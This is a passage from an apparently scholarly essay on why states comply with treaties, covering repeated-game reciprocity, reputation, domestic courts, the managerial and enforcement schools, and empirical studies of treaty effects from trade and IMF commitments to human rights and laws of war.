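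Coordination is not enforcement, because nobody imposes the nuisance. The rule still has an effect, since governments might otherwise use several frequencies, but no government gives up anything it badly wanted. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman, 2006) adds that states can solve such problems without law, for instance by exchanging letters or following whoever moves first. Coordination also fails when circumstances change. Two equally strong neighbours may respect a border because crossing it would mean a ruinous war, but if one becomes strong enough to win with few losses, it could gain by crossing.

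### Reciprocity

Fishing quotas are harder to maintain than agreements on radio frequencies, because each state would like the others to keep the quota while it overfishes. Suppose that Arden and Belmar, from the invented fishing treaty, have the gulf to themselves. If both keep the quota, each earns 3 million a year. If both overfish, the stock thins and each earns 1 million. If only one overfishes, it earns 5 million and the other earns nothing. In any single year, each state earns more by overfishing, whatever the other does. It earns 5 million instead of 3 million if the other keeps the quota, and 1 million instead of nothing if the other overfishes. Both therefore overfish and earn 1 million each, although they could have earned 3 million each by keeping the quota, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma.

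The result can change if they play every year. Suppose each state keeps the quota until the other breaks it, then overfishes permanently. Arden has to weigh one very good year against the many poor ones that follow. It also values later money less. Let d be the weight it puts on money next year relative to money this year, so that at d = 0.9, 3 million next year is worth 2.7 million now.

- Keeping the quota for ever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which equals 3/(1 − d).
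- Breaking it now is worth 5 + d + d² + …, which equals 5 + d/(1 − d).

At d = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 million to Arden and cheating 14 million. At d = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 million and cheating about 5.7 million, so Arden cheats. The two are equal at 0.5. In general, if T is the payoff from cheating alone, R the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff from mutual breach, restraint can last only if

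d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Belmar does not have to overfish for ever to deter Arden. At d = 0.9, two years of retaliation would cost Arden 3.4 million, more than the 2 million it gains by cheating. One year would cost it 1.8 million, slightly less than that gain.

Restraint is harder when cheating brings a larger gain. If a state could earn 50 million by being the only one to cheat, d would have to be at least 47/49, or about 0.96. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If Arden can overfish for k years before Belmar finds out and responds, d to the power k must reach the same threshold.

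| Yearly profit from cheating alone | Years before the other side responds | Lowest d at which restraint can last |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 million | 3 | 0.79 |
| 50 million | 1 | 0.96 |
| 50 million | 3 | 0.99 |
| Either | It never can | None |

The last row covers a state that cheats and wins so decisively that nobody can ever retaliate, for example by conquering its rival after a secret arms build-up. In that case, a state that cared only about its own payoff would cheat no matter how patient it was. Some people fear that a race to build advanced AI could end this way.

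According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has shaped most research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In that research, institutions help mainly by telling members who is complying. As the table shows, when inspectors cut the delay from three years to one, states need less patience to keep the rule, even if the inspectors never punish anybody.

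Restraint can last when the formula's condition is met, but it isn't guaranteed. Mutual overfishing is also stable, at any value of d, because neither state gains by being the only one to stop. The formula also treats a state as a single long-lived person. Brewster (2009) objects in *The limits of reputation on compliance* that governments make the decisions and usually expect to be gone long before the state is. Suppose Arden's ministers would give next year a weight of 0.95 if they were sure to be in office, but think they have an even chance of losing power before then and don't care what happens after they lose it. Their effective d is about 0.48, which is too low even for the easiest case in the table.

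Reciprocity counts as enforcement. A treaty that survives because of reciprocity is therefore evidence that states respond to expected punishment, even if its text has no penalty clause.

Reciprocity gives states a reason to respect each other's diplomats, because a government that jails a foreign envoy puts its own envoys abroad at risk. Reciprocity works badly for human rights. If one state tortures its prisoners, another gains nothing by torturing its own. Hoffman, Caleo and colleagues (2015) explain in *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* that human rights treaties rely on reports, monitoring and individual complaints because the parties have no exchange of benefits to suspend. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) raises a similar doubt about the treaty that created that court, since retaliation, reciprocity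 and reputation all seem to give states little reason to comply with it.

Retaliation is harder in large groups. If five states share the gulf and Arden cheats, the other four cannot overfish in reply without hurting one another. A weak state also cannot do much to a strong one. Ambos and Scheybani (2026), in *A Path For Middle Powers and a Rules-Based International Order*, argue on grounds of realpolitik that states with limited power need international law. That explains why weak states want the rules, but not why strong states keep them.

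### Reputation

A government known for keeping its promises can get more in return for them. Guzman bases a theory of compliance on this advantage. Other governments judge a state by how much it will give up to keep its word, so they revise their judgment only when it acts differently than they expected.

If other states believe that a reliable state would sacrifice up to 10 million to keep a promise and an unreliable one up to 4 million, a state's choice shows them which kind it is only when keeping the promise would cost between 4 and 10 million. Both kinds would keep a treaty at a cost of 2 million, and neither would keep one at a cost of 15 million. In Guzman's example, Iceland would earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. A government would also lose little credit for neglecting an environmental treaty during a civil war, when its officials could not safely reach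 parts of the country.

Reputation therefore restrains states least when they are most tempted to break a rule. Guzman accepts this, and expects stronger motives to outweigh the law more often in national security than in trade. He claims only that reputation tips decisions that were already close. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that reputation can matter more in security than Guzman suggests. A violation can mark a state out as a threat, so that rivals arm or ally against it, which harms it more than being left out of a treaty.

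Reputation counts as enforcement once other governments act on it, for example by demanding harder terms from a violator. That threat is more believable than a boycott of Arden's cod, because governments lose little by demanding harder terms, whereas the boycott would leave Belmar short of fish.

Brewster doubts that reputation can support as much compliance as Guzman hopes. Foreigners may blame a breach on the government of the day, and an election can then largely repair the damage. When George W. Bush's administration detained suspects at Guantánamo Bay, critics argued that it had hurt America's reputation for keeping the Geneva Conventions. A successor could restore that reputation fairly easily if foreigners blamed Bush, but could do little about it, and so had less reason to try, if they blamed the powers of the presidency.

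A breach may also be weak evidence of how a state will treat other kinds of treaty. Brewster suggests that a Green party that won power might keep environmental treaties more faithfully than its predecessor but break a trade agreement that restricted environmental rules. Guzman replies that separate reputations can make the law stronger in some areas. If only trade decisions affect a country's reputation in trade, each decision matters more, and a country that wants new trade deals has good reason to comply. But a country with no interest in new environmental treaties would have little to lose by breaking the old ones.

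The threat of being shut out of future treaties is also weaker for shared problems such as climate change. Excluding a state from the next climate treaty because it broke the last one would hurt the climate, so other states will probably let it back in.

Brewster's most serious objection is that no evidence could count against the theory if reputation explains every treaty that states keep and stronger motives explain every treaty they break. Guzman's model does imply that an unexpected breach should damage a state's reputation more than an expected one. Researchers could test that, but they would need to estimate how tempted a state was to breach without looking at what it eventually did.

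Actual cases usually mix reputation with threats. In 1989 the members of CITES, the treaty on endangered species, banned the ivory trade. Japan, a major buyer, had a legal right to opt out but accepted the ban. The head of its environment agency said that Japan wanted to avoid isolation. However, Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, report that the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions, and that opting out might have ended Japan's hopes of hosting the next conference. We therefore can't tell how much Japan's concern for its reputation contributed to its decision.

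### Courts, officials and voters

People inside a country can also press their government to keep a treaty it has signed. The American legal scholar Harold Koh described a process in which campaigners, officials or companies challenge a government in some forum, the forum interprets the rule, and the government writes that interpretation into its own laws and procedures. Breaking the rule later means breaking domestic law as well.

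In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which Dutch courts can apply directly. No foreign government had threatened the Netherlands, but it met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions.

Officials can have a similar influence without a lawsuit. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against ballistic missiles. Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to develop such defences in space and proposed a reading of the treaty that would have allowed it to test them. Congress insisted on the traditional, stricter reading. As Chayes and Chayes recount, the Defense Department then set up a legal unit to check every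 planned test against detailed internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret, and it often approved a device because of design limits that no outsider could see. The United States would probably not have accepted the same excuse from the Soviet Union.

Domestic law can fail completely to hold a state to international law when the legislature wants the breach. In 1971 the US Congress allowed imports of chrome from Rhodesia, which was under United Nations sanctions. Opponents sued, and in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) a federal appeals court held that Congress was free to override the country's treaty obligations. Other countries may have no independent court to hear such a case.

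Voters can push a government to keep a rule or to break it. Downs and colleagues blame domestic lobbies for many violations of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO. A politician who protects a struggling industry may gain more support than he loses. Governments know they may want to do this one day, so they agree to penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat in a crisis.

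Dutch judges are part of the Dutch state, so their order is not enforcement under the definition used so far, which requires an outsider. A critic may find that too convenient, since a court order seems a clear case of enforcement. But the definition suits a negotiator who asks whether a treaty needs sanctions, because the negotiator wants to know what foreign governments must be ready to do. If the other side's courts are reliable, those governments may not have to do anything.

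### Habit and obligation

Governments make too many decisions to keep reconsidering every treaty. Once Arden has ratified the fishing treaty, an official prints the quota on each boat's licence every January, and nobody recalculates whether the treaty still benefits Arden. Chayes and Chayes argue that bureaucracies normally treat rules this way, and that an official who proposes to break one openly will find it hard to persuade others.

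"On Compliance", a 1993 paper by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that governments feel obliged to keep treaties. Its main evidence is how carefully states negotiate them. Foreign ministries would hardly spend years arguing over wording, the paper reasons, unless they expected it to constrain both them and the other side. This is some evidence of a sense of obligation, but a government that feared only retaliation would negotiate just as carefully, because the wording determines which acts might provoke it.

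The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gives some evidence of how a state treats legal duty under pressure. State Department lawyers, then led by Abram Chayes, advised that Soviet missiles in Cuba were not an armed attack and that the United States needed the approval of the Organization of American States before it used force. President Kennedy obtained that approval and chose a naval quarantine rather than an air strike. Chayes and Chayes say that the law was one of the arguments, but that it would be foolish to claim it decided the matter. The air strike also risked nuclear war, which was reason enough to avoid it.

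Habit and duty are separate from enforcement, but they are the hardest motives to prove, since a government acting out of habit looks like one that has calculated that the rule is worth keeping. Habit is probably strongest in routine matters. Once a rule becomes burdensome enough to reach the cabinet, somebody will weigh whether to keep following it.

### What a written text adds

Reciprocity and reputation can work without a document. States respected each other's envoys long before they wrote a treaty about it. But for retaliation to work, states must agree on what counts as a breach. If Arden thinks the quota covers only cod landed in its own ports and Belmar thinks it covers all cod, each may believe that the other cheated first, and they could spend years punishing each other over a misunderstanding. A text reduces this risk by defining a breach in advance.

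A written rule also changes what an act means to other states. Without the ABM Treaty, a Soviet missile defence would have been a lawful military project, and the United States would have answered it with a project of its own. Chayes and Chayes argue that the same defence, built in violation of the treaty, would have caused a hostile reaction across the whole relationship.

In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. This one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed northeast over Siberia. The Soviet government first denied a breach, saying the radar was for tracking objects in space. American officials raised the violation repeatedly and linked it to progress on future arms agreements. In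 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to remove the radar.

A government accused of breaking a written rule can deny the facts, justify its conduct or withdraw from the treaty. Each choice is risky, because others may disprove a denial, a justification has to fit the treaty's words, and withdrawal is public. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, American officials used the treaty's wording to rule out the Soviet excuses one by one. This worked partly because the Soviet government also wanted new agreements and had reason to think the radar was delaying them. Without the treaty, the United States would have had much weaker grounds for demanding that the Soviet Union tear down a radar on its own soil.

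Written rules also have weaknesses. Earlier Soviet radars stood up to 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge of such a large country. The United States did not object, and some observers thought this had encouraged the Soviet Union to build at Krasnoyarsk. Precise wording helps with such disputes but creates loopholes. GATT banned import quotas, so when American steelmakers demanded protection from Japan, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their sales "voluntarily".

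A treaty's text also cannot stop a state from leaving openly. The United States gave six months' notice under the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause and left lawfully in June 2002. The notice still helped the other side. In the repeated game, a state that cheats gains an advantage before its rival responds, and a state that announces its departure gives up much of that advantage.

### Is it the law or the interest?

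Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, accept much of this and still conclude that international law does little. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), they studied four old areas of custom: neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime, and control of the sea. They found that states mostly followed the supposed rules because their interests happened to coincide. Otherwise, states complied because of repeated dealings with one another in pairs or coercion by strong states. In their book *The Limits of International Law* (2005), they also doubted that treaties can solve genuine collective problems among many states.

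In a passage Guzman quotes, Goldsmith and Posner make perhaps the best argument in their book. They write that states keep treaties for the same basic reason they keep non-legal agreements, which is that they fear retaliation or a loss of reputation. On this view, calling an agreement law adds nothing if a non-legal agreement would have the same effect.

One answer is that a rule can change what is in a state's interest. Suppose a quota gives Arden more to lose by overfishing. If Arden then keeps the quota for selfish reasons, it still does so because of the rule. Goldsmith and Posner's own category of repeated dealings is a counterexample to the claim that states keep a rule only where their interests would have led to the same conduct without it, as with Switzerland and whaling.

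Their point about legal status is harder to answer. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet bloc accepted human rights commitments, states that it is not legally binding. Chayes and Chayes still count such texts among the catalysts of the 1980s revolutions in Eastern Europe, because dissidents could quote their governments' promises back at them. If they are right, a written promise can matter without being law, which supports the view that text has power but not the view that this power comes from its being a treaty.

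In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (2021), Posner and Goldsmith wrote that their book "has aged well" and that the idealistic view of international law could not explain the turmoil in world politics. That turmoil is a problem for the view that states rarely break rules, but it does not show how states would have behaved without the rules.

### Management or punishment?

Chayes and Chayes start from Henkin's remark that states rarely break their obligations, but they admit that nobody has supplied the evidence for it. They also find it unclear how to count compliance, and ask how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore treat states' tendency to comply as a working assumption.

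The managerial school holds that most breaches are not deliberate. The wording may be unclear, the government may lack the means to comply, or the change may take time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it covered. Most of those that had not were developing countries without the necessary experts. Fining them would have been pointless, and the treaty's members looked for ways to help them. The managerial approach relies on clearer rules, technical and financial help, openness and persuasion.

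Downs and colleagues argue that states comply so well because most of their treaties are shallow, and that deeper treaties need more punishment. They model two countries that each start with a 100 per cent tariff and value the next period at 95 per cent of the current one. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The limit arises because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cuts get deeper. This reason applies more generally, though the exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs.

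The model also shows that international law can limit retaliation too tightly to deter a breach. For deterrence, the violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the breach. Lawful countermeasures and WTO retaliation, however, must match the harm to the victim. If a breach earns Arden 10 million and costs Belmar 4 million, a lawful response of 4 million will not deter Arden.

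Downs and colleagues find that the historical record mostly fits their argument. The SALT II agreement of 1979, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, allowed weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Trade rules and European integration became deeper, and in both cases member states strengthened enforcement at the same time. But this is a correlation among a few cases, and states may have accepted stronger courts because they already trusted one another more.

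The two schools often read the same evidence differently. The political scientist Robert Keohane searched two centuries of American foreign policy for treaty commitments so inconvenient that the government seriously considered breaking them, and found only about forty interesting cases. Chayes and Chayes cite this as a sign that states rarely break treaties on purpose. It could equally mean that the United States rarely made commitments that were inconvenient to keep.

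From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but captains could easily ignore it because nobody was watching. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, which keep it from mixing with oil. The tanks were expensive, yet compliance was almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to a rule that inspectors could easily check, but Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. Both seem to be right, because the threat of detention would not have deterred discharges that nobody saw, and inspection without that threat would have given shipowners little reason to buy the tanks.

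The managerial school's best counterexamples are the arms treaties signed at the end of the Cold War, which required deep cuts but had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist, but suspect that these treaties changed less than they appear to have, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. That explanation fits the later treaties better than the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Soviet Union signed and largely carried out before it collapsed, though its leader already wanted to cut military spending. Either side could also have rebuilt its missiles if the other had cheated, so the lack of a penalty clause did not mean that they expected no response to cheating.

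Near the end of their article, Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices, political transitions and new ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They still recommend enforcement because governments know how to use it, whereas nobody knows how to change a foreign government's mind about, for example, the value of whales.

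## Do treaties with penalties work better?

Chayes and Chayes called the effort to put sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time" (quoted in *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement*, 2006). Downs and colleagues thought that deep treaties needed sanctions. Both sides argued from selected cases. Researchers could try to settle the question by comparing many treaties with and without penalty clauses, but few treaties have such clauses, and the governments that accept penalties may differ from those that refuse.

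### How common penalty clauses are

In a random sample of agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that only about half contained any procedure for settling disputes. Penalties seem to be rarer. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* states that few treaties provide for international enforcement, and it discusses a study by the political scientists Skodvin and Hovi, which lists five that do.

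Koremenos (2011) argues that negotiators sometimes deliberately leave penalties out of a treaty and rely on informal ones, like Belmar's threatened boycott in the invented fishing treaty. Researchers who sort treaties by their texts will therefore count some treaties backed by informal penalties as unenforced. Their comparison can show what a penalty clause adds, but it may understate the effect of punishment.

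### The largest review

In 2022 the Canadian lawyer Steven Hoffman and his colleagues published *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, the first attempt to pool the statistical research on treaties of every kind. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records, found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect, and pooled the 82 of higher quality. The review covered only 53 treaties, whereas the American political scientist Beth Simmons once counted about 3,000 in force among three or more states. The 53 are also unrepresentative, because researchers study treaties that interest them and whose results they can measure.

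The studies measured things as different as trade flows and torture. Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the team converted each result into a Z-statistic to compare them. In its usual form, this is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose one study finds that a treaty raised trade by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5, and another finds that a treaty cut torture by 30 per cent, with a standard error of 20. Their Z-statistics are 4 and 1.5. The trade treaty scores higher, although most people would prefer the cut in torture. The Z-statistic shows how clearly a study detected an effect more than how large the effect was. Customs officers count imports every month, while torturers hide what they do, so trade treaties may score higher partly because their data are better.

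Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security, the team found no measurable effect in the intended direction. These results are averages for each field, so some individual treaties may have worked.

The team also compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that without it, future treaties in these other fields are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". This strongly supports the view that treaties need penalties to work.

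### Two environmental treaties

The evidence behind that sentence is thin. Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, reports how many of the treaties had enforcement mechanisms:

| Subject | Treaties studied | With enforcement mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security | 28 | 0 |

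Outside trade and finance, the finding about enforcement comes from two environmental treaties. Most of the treaties they are compared with deal with different subjects. It is probably easier to make a few factories stop producing a chemical than to make thousands of police officers stop beating suspects, with or without penalties. It would be fairer to compare the two with the other three environmental treaties, but five treaties are too few to support a general rule. No security or human rights treaty in the review had an enforcement mechanism, so the review can't show what penalties would do in those fields.

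The team planned the comparison in advance, which makes the result less likely to be one chance correlation among many. But their definition of enforcement seems to have narrowed. The published plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counted "naming and shaming" and measures that states used outside the treaty's text as enforcement. In the results, enforcement meant a specific consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose. Many more treaties would have counted as enforced under the first definition.

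Even with a larger sample, researchers would still need to know why some treaties have penalties and others do not. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already want to succeed, which would make penalties look more useful than they are. Negotiators may also insist on penalties where they expect the most cheating, which would have the opposite effect.

According to Mathieu Poirier, a co-author of the review, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. This counts against the idea that a treaty needs a penalty clause to change conduct. It is weaker evidence that trade treaties need no punishment, because a government whose exporters lose a market can usually find a way to retaliate even if the treaty has no penalty clause.

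### Why effects may be largest at signature

The studies in the review that measured effects from the time a treaty was signed found the largest effects. Hoffman's *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, reports much smaller effects at ratification and none when treaties came into force.

Hoffman and Poirier suspect that the negotiations produce much of a treaty's effect. Officials from different countries meet repeatedly, campaigners get involved and newspapers cover the talks, but this activity fades once the treaty is in force. If they are right, penalty clauses cannot directly explain most of what treaties achieve, since nobody can use such a clause before the treaty is in force. A government might still change its policy early because it expects penalties later.

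Governments may instead sign a treaty when they are already changing their conduct, in which case a study that starts at signature would credit the treaty with a change already under way. The studies that start at signature may also cover different treaties from those that start later. The timing gives reason to doubt that legal force alone changes conduct, but it does not prove that diplomacy changes it.

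### When a wildlife treaty seems to save babies

Evidence beyond this review supports the trade results. In *Does the WTO promote trade?*, Campos, Larch and colleagues collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the WTO and its forerunner, GATT. The estimates varied widely, but on average membership raised trade between members by about 23 per cent.

Poirier and Hoffman also credit GATT with reducing child labour and easing migration, but there is more reason to doubt these effects. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) ran something like a placebo test. They took 16 published studies of outcomes that had little to do with trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country had a legislature, and repeated the 94 original calculations after adding whether each country belonged to GATT or the WTO. Membership seemed, for example, to lengthen lives by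 about 2 per cent. It appeared to matter in about 32 of the calculations (34 per cent), when chance alone should have produced nine or ten statistically significant results.

Trade might have some of these effects by making countries richer, so Chaudoin and colleagues repeated the test with CITES, the endangered species treaty. They again found far too many effects. Joining CITES appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1 per cent and the likelihood of political instability by 43 per cent, though a treaty on wildlife trade could not plausibly do either. Countries that join treaties probably differ from others in ways that the data do not record. The standard statistical corrections often failed to remove this problem, and some created new false results.

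A statistically significant correlation between joining a treaty and behaving well is weak evidence that the treaty improved behavior, especially when the researcher can't explain why some similar countries stayed out. But none of this means that a third of the published findings about treaties are false.

### A promise to the International Monetary Fund

The best-known attempt to separate a treaty's effect from the character of its members concerns foreign exchange. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Under article VIII of its founding treaty, a member can promise not to restrict payments for imports, interest and other current transactions. If Peru makes this promise, it must let a Peruvian importer obtain the currency to pay a German factory. Members can put off the promise for decades, but they cannot withdraw it once they make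 it.

The IMF may stop lending to a country that breaks its promise under Article VIII, but it has seldom done so. Members who vote to punish another country may have to worry about being punished later themselves. Article VIII therefore comes close to a rule without enforcement, although it has a penalty on paper.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Many that had promised not to restrict payments did so anyway. The Dominican Republic was bound by the promise for all 31 years and restricted payments in every one. To test whether the promise still had an effect, Simmons compared countries that had made it with countries in similar economic conditions that had not. A typical country that had not made the promise had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments in a given year, compared with 69 per cent for an otherwise identical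 country that had. The difference peaked at 27 percentage points two years after a country had last imposed restrictions, when it might easily relapse, and almost disappeared after six years.

The IMF does not seem to be the reason countries kept the promise, because those that borrowed from the IMF were more likely to break it. Democracies kept it no better than other states, but countries with strong courts and secure property rights kept it much better. Governments also broke it more often when their neighbours did. Simmons concludes that traders and investors enforced the promise, since they could take their business to a country whose word they trusted.

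This supports the idea that treaties can work without official punishment, but it gives less support to the idea that promises work without any punishment at all. Some of what investors do is not enforcement in the sense used so far, because an investor who can't get money out of Peru will leave whether or not Peru promised anything. The promise makes a difference only if breaking it makes investors trust Peru less than the restrictions alone would.

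von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to argue that the promise itself did little. Countries that had made it restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed, against 76 per cent for the others. But IMF officials usually encouraged countries to make the promise after they had removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in the four years before they did so. Crediting article VIII with their good behaviour is a bit like crediting a diploma with what its holder learned before the exam.

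Ordinary statistical methods can adjust for a country's growth or reserves, but not for unmeasured differences, such as a finance minister privately coming to favor free markets. Von Stein tried to infer these differences by first estimating how likely each country was to sign, given its measured circumstances. A country that signed when the estimate was low probably had some unmeasured reason. If such countries also restricted payments less often than expected, the same reason may explain both, and the method subtracts its influence from the apparent effect of signing. Von Stein found clear signs of unmeasured differences among the signatories, and adjusting for them cut the estimated effect by about half.

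In the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a promise can attract governments that are already willing to comply and also hold them to it later, when their circumstances change. They added that a government might lift restrictions early because it plans to sign, so the improvement before signing would be partly an effect of the treaty. Von Stein answered that countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards, which is odd if they were trying to build a reputation.

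Simmons and Hopkins were more persuasive on the statistics. Von Stein had changed several things at once, including how the model accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions. When Simmons and Hopkins removed just the correction for hidden differences, the estimate rose from 13 points to only 16, so most of the gap between the two articles came from other choices.

They then looked for pairs of countries with similar economies and the same record of restrictions over four years, where only one country went on to sign. A government that believes in open markets should show it in other policies too, so they also compared the countries' GATT membership and openness to foreign capital. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 countries that signed.

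| Estimate | Fall in the chance of restrictions, in percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons, at the peak | 27 | |
| Von Stein, as Simmons and Hopkins reproduced it | 13 | −3.5 to 28.5 |
| Simmons and Hopkins, year of signing | 18 | −0.7 to 35.6 |
| Simmons and Hopkins, year after signing | 24 | 3.9 to 43.1 |

The intervals overlap so much that the data provide little basis for choosing between the two sides. Matching also cannot rule out a difference that none of the measures captured. Still, Simmons and Hopkins point out that even their lowest estimates imply an 11 per cent chance of relapse with the promise and a 24 per cent chance without it. The promise probably restrained some governments for the first few years, though nobody knows by how much.

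### Human rights and stricter monitors

Human rights treaties are a harder test because neither reciprocity nor investors do much to protect them. Oona Hathaway's 2002 article *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years. Governments that had ratified the treaties often treated people no better than governments that had not, and sometimes treated them worse. Hathaway suggested that governments earn praise for ratifying whether or not they change their behavior, and that ratifying may even relieve the pressure on them to improve.

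The worst result in Poirier and Hoffman's review was for the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with poorer human rights records and more child labour. They explain this result in a similar way, since nearly every country joined the convention within a few years of its adoption in 1989, leaving researchers almost no non-members to compare with its members.

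The records are also a problem. Most studies turn the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department into scores. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the people writing these reports had become stricter and better informed, so a country whose prisons never changed would appear to get worse. Fariss estimated how far the standard had shifted by comparing the reports with records of mass killings and other extreme abuses, which researchers can revise as new evidence appears. After this correction, human rights had improved on average since the early 1980s, and countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture, which had looked worse than the rest, now looked better.

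David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the improvement depends on Fariss's assumptions about which records were compiled to a constant standard. The correction also does not account for the fact that less repressive governments may be more willing to ratify. But it greatly weakens the claim that these treaties do harm.

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons found that human rights treaties brought the clearest gains in countries that were neither stable democracies nor harsh dictatorships. A stable democracy has little to improve, and nobody can safely sue under a harsh dictatorship. In the countries between the two, campaigners had a reason to invoke a treaty and some chance of being heard. The pressure there comes from a country's own citizens and courts, so a penalty clause that depends on foreign governments would not obviously add to it, and the absence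 of one is a poor predictor of whether the treaty will work.

### Laws of war

In war, by contrast, the other side can hit back immediately. James Morrow's article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) examined how warring states in the twentieth century treated prisoners and civilians and handled other matters covered by the laws of war. Each side's conduct tended to resemble its enemy's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. The states themselves did the retaliating, but the treaties seem to have made it more orderly, perhaps because both sides had agreed beforehand on what counted as a breach.

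Reciprocity worked less well where individual soldiers could break the rules without orders. A government can tightly control a few special weapons, but it cannot watch every soldier who takes a prisoner. Morrow also found that ratification was associated with better conduct by democracies but not by dictatorships.

*Covenants without the Sword* (2006), by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, found that states that had joined treaties protecting civilians were no less likely than other states to kill enemy civilians on purpose. This gloomier result is compatible with Morrow's, since he also found the law weakest in protecting civilians. A state that is winning may have little to fear from retaliation against its own civilians.

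### Keeping a treaty at a price

Few studies document states giving something up to comply with a treaty. One exception concerns the International Criminal Court. After 2002 the United States pressed the court's members to sign agreements promising never to hand over Americans to it, and threatened to cut off military aid to those that refused. Many lawyers thought that signing would breach a member's duties to the court, so members that kept the treaty could expect to be punished for it.

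Judith Kelley found in 2007 that many members refused anyway, and that governments that had strongly supported the court and countries with a strong rule of law refused more often. Some of them may have refused because they liked the court, and would have defended it even if they hadn't ratified anything. But the link with the rule of law is what we would expect if some governments also minded breaking their word. It also fits the article VIII results, in which countries with strong domestic legal systems kept their promise to the IMF more often.

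### Do voters mind a breach?

If voters punish leaders who break treaties, a government may have reason to comply even when other states won't punish it. Researchers can test whether voters do this with survey experiments, which avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning which respondents hear about the treaty. One group reads a description of a policy, and another reads the same description plus a sentence saying the policy would violate international law.

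In an American experiment that Geoffrey Wallace published in 2013, people who were told that torture was against international law supported torture somewhat less than others did. Other experiments on torture have found little or no effect. Chaudoin, who led the placebo test on the WTO, ran an experiment on trade barriers and found that people disliked breaking an agreement if they had no firm views on trade, but otherwise mostly stuck to their views.

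That pattern should worry a government that hopes public opinion will enforce its treaties. Voters seem most willing to defend a rule when they care little about the policy, but the breaches that tempt a government are often ones that part of the public badly wants. Telling people about the law can even backfire. When Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree told some respondents in Turkey, which was then hosting millions of Syrians, about their country's treaty obligations to refugees, it made them less willing to support refugees.

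## Do promises not to attack hold without enforcement?

A government deciding whether to invade a neighbour usually has far more at stake than one deciding whether to restrict payments for imports. Yet in 1928 governments renounced war in a treaty without penalties, and in 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders in a document that obliged nobody to defend them. Critics of unenforced treaties cite both, but defenders of the 1928 treaty think it did more than almost any other treaty to end conquest.

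### A treaty of two articles

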